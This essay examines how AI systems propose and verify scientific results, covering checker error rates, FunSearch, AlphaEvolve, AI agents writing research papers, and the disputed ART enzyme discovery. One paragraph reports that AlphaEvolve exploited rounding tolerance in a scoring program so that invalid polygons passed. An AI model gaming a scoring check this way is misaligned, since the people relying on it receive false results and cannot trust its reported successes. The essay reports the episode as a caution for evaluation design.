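Suppose a model makes 1,000 proposals and 1% of them are correct. A checker passes all 10 correct ones, but also 5% of the 990 wrong ones, or about 50. Of the 60 proposals that reach human reviewers, only 17% are correct.

A success rate of 1% is realistic for hard problems. Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that systematic studies had found success rates of perhaps 1% or 2% per problem. At the time, AI had helped to solve about 50 Erdős problems.

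In general, if a fraction p of the proposals is correct, and the checker passes a fraction s of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones, the share of passed proposals that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

With p at 1% and s at 100%, the result depends heavily on f:

| Wrong proposals that pass | Number out of 990 | Share of passed proposals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
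| 0.1% | 1 | 91% |
| 5% | 50 | 17% |
| 20% | 198 | 5% |

If an expert needs a day to judge each proposal, the 60 from the first example take about three months. A company can easily pay for 100,000 proposals instead of 1,000, but the expert would then have about 6,000 to judge, which would take about 24 years.

Another automatic check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it passes every correct proposal and 5% of the remaining 50 wrong ones, the experts receive 10 correct proposals and two or three wrong ones. If it makes the same mistakes as the original checker, they still receive all 60 proposals. If the two checkers are language models trained on similar data, the number is probably somewhere in between.

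### Evolving programs against a score

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2023, uses an automatic score to make up for a high rate of failure. People first write a program that scores solutions and a simple program that produces one. FunSearch picks a few high-scoring programs from its collection, gives them to a language model and prompts it to write a better one. It runs the new program, adds it to the collection if it works, and repeats the cycle, often around a million times. To keep one early success from dominating the search, FunSearch maintains several separate collections and periodically replaces the weakest half of them using programs from the others.

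One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem. It starts with a grid of 3⁸ = 6,561 points, each with eight coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2. The goal is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. The largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a program that built one with 512. The new set is easy to check. For each of the 130,816 pairs of chosen points, a computer finds the third point on their line and confirms that it is not in the set.

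The language model behind FunSearch was weak by current standards, but it could still contribute to a new result because rejecting a useless program took almost no effort. This is one of the clearest cases of sustained attention making up for limited reasoning strength, though people had supplied the problem, the scoring function and the starting program.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses stronger models than FunSearch and can change whole programs rather than a single function. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Google also reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

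In November 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner reported testing AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several.

AlphaEvolve was also very good at finding faults in the scoring programs. One problem asked for a polygon in which each corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The scoring program allowed for tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve placed many corners at almost the same spot, where the program counted unequal distances as equal. Exact arithmetic would prevent this trick, but someone has to notice the problem first. A longer search has more chances to find such a fault, and once it does, the cycle spreads the trick because it scores well.

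A score can mislead even without a loophole. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally good, but random variation in the test gives their scores a standard deviation of about one point. The top scorer will be about 3.2 points above average purely by luck. Retesting it on new data removes most of this false advantage.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list several later projects that apply the same approach to AI itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds an archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and keeps agents based on their scores on two programming benchmarks. In another project, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and reportedly beat the human baseline. AIDE2 improves the tools and instructions for automated experiments, and tests its changes on separate benchmarks before keeping them.

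### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to see how agents do when success can't be reduced to a number. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data.

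For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional money for computing and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. An author of the original paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper.

The agents did nearly all of the engineering themselves, though the researchers had to fix one bug in the harness. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Of the 11 colleagues of the team who made a prediction, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

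The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper received a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers found the data and experiments poorly motivated and the writing very hard to follow. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap."

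The agents' use of their time helps explain these results. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small tests that could easily have missed a real effect. It had about 110 hours left but never changed course again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had the time and money to keep working on ambitious ideas, but they gave those up quickly and persisted mostly in defending weak ones.

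Feedback from another agent did not fix this. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including the one about generalizing from six failed signals. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more careful but no more interesting.

These reviews don't show the beginnings of an automatic checker for research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Such a reviewer would never pass a correct answer, so its s in the formula above would be zero.

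The team repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly. It found a real dataset in which the data had changed over time, an improvement over the mostly artificial data in the earlier run, but like that run it produced no new contribution.

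Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The criticisms are specific enough that these biases probably don't explain both rejections. But the team didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's strongest models, so newer systems may do better.

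The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to reviewers who don't know where they came from. This removes one bias, but reviewers' decisions are noisy, so submitting more papers raises the chance of an acceptance even if the papers are no better. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Suppose a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance. A developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and can announce it without mentioning the rest. The AI Scientist-v2 does report all three of its submissions to a workshop, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold.

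### A repeating pattern in virus DNA

In biology, a model can generate ideas quickly, but people can check only some of them quickly. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced that Claude had made this discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists."

The scientists had asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that 949 agent sessions ran for 21.5 hours and used 215.6 million tokens. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the agents collected over 200,000 possible enzymes, identified about 3,500 candidate systems and chose around 20 for closer study.

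Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an agent noticed a row of repeating DNA units, each about 200 DNA letters long, next to one enzyme's gene in viruses that infect bacteria. A gene for an unknown protein accompanies them. Anthropic named the system ART and compared its layout to that of CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

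A 2021 paper on a virus called MarsHill had already described the enzyme and a neighboring region of DNA, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Claude's contribution was to recognize the repeats, connect them with the extra gene and propose that the three parts form one system.

Anthropic also tested how easily its models could recognize the pattern. When researchers put the DNA directly into the prompt, the four most capable models identified the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When one model received the same DNA in files, along with analysis tools, the rate fell to 32%. In 39% of the attempts with files, the model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. So a model could easily recognize the pattern if it read the DNA itself. The large search helped mainly by leading a model to the right DNA, much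 as Swanson had to find the right two groups of articles before he could connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome.

Checking the biology has gone more slowly. Anthropic's scientists looked at data from a 2022 experiment on infection by a related virus and found many small RNA molecules that came from the repeats. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found such molecules again. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or uses these RNAs, or what the system does for the virus. Humans carry out all the experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. If each of the 20 candidates the agents selected in a day needed three months of laboratory work, one team would need five years to study them all.

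### The Copenhagen group's account

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He says he found them in 2022 and that his group used the same 2022 data to identify the associated RNAs more than a year ago, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. The group had not published this work. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* reports that the group called the systems "jumbotrons" and that Mestre rejects the comparison with CRISPR.

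He had also given Claude drafts of his dissertation and other unpublished material. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he can't show that Anthropic took his group's work. He thinks information from his drafts may have reached the model through training, but finds it more plausible that people supplied more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team has no access to them and that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART.

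Anthropic's test gives some reason to doubt that the model needed Mestre's drafts, since several models could see the repeats by reading the DNA sequence in the prompt. But the test can't show whether something in training had made this enzyme seem worth a closer look. Infobae reports that in the same week, a team including Stanford researchers described similar arrays next to another family of enzymes, using a model trained only on DNA, so such patterns may simply have become easier to find.

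It is harder to tell from outside how much humans directed the work. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He also says AI agents can pursue "a very large number of unproductive paths rapidly," which is a fair description of this search.

If Mestre's account is right, specialists already knew about the system but hadn't published it. The agents would then have rediscovered it in a day, without finding out what it does. The speed is impressive, but we can't compare that day directly with the group's four years, because the group was also studying how the systems work.

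### Theories that look worse at first

Biologists agree on which experiments would show what ART does, but a new theory may not do well even on the obvious tests. Tao's example is the Sun-centered system that Copernicus published in 1543. It was simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centered system but predicted the planets' positions less accurately, because astronomers had been refining Ptolemy's system for over a thousand years. The Sun-centered theory became the more accurate one only in 1609, when Kepler replaced Copernicus's circular orbits with ellipses.

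A search that kept whichever theory predicted best would have discarded Copernicus's in 1543 and might have gone on adding corrections to Ptolemy's. Patel concludes that verifying a correct idea can take decades or even millennia. Faster checking would not have helped, since it would only have confirmed sooner that Ptolemy's predictions were better.

A quick check can also favor a false theory. Kepler fitted his third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, to only six planets. Johann Bode later promoted a formula for the distances themselves. It fitted the known planets, and then Uranus and the asteroid Ceres when astronomers discovered them. But it put Neptune almost 39 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, when the true figure is about 30. Bode's formula had passed the tests available at first, as Kepler's correct law had, but its fit was a coincidence.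 An AI system that tried thousands of formulas on six data points would find many more such coincidences.

Tao adds that whether an idea is fruitful depends partly on what later scientists do with it, so developers may never be able to train a model to recognize fruitful ideas the way they train it to solve well-defined problems.

One reply is that a model doesn't have to choose between theories so early. An astronomer has only one career, but copies of a model could develop Copernicus's theory and Ptolemy's at the same time. Patel makes a similar point about mathematics, where a company could give each of a million copies a different problem. A harness could reward simplicity as well as accuracy, or guarantee every theory a certain amount of work before comparing it with the others. FunSearch does something like this on a small scale by keeping separate collections of programs, though it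 scores them all the same way.

Models could also design experiments to tell the theories apart. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays nearer to us than the Sun, so it should never look almost full. In Copernicus's system, it sometimes should, and in 1610 Galileo saw that it does. A model that had compared the two theories could have proposed this observation long before Galileo made it.

But someone would still have had to invent the telescope. The result also didn't rule out Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, because that system predicts the same phases. A more direct test is to look for a slight shift in the positions of nearby stars as the Earth moves. Aristarchus proposed a Sun-centered system in the third century BC, and his critics already knew that there should be such a shift, but it was too small for anyone to measure until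 1838.

Current agents may not keep pursuing theories without firm rules. Kirgis and colleagues required their two agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless another agent judged the exploration sufficient. Both still abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours.
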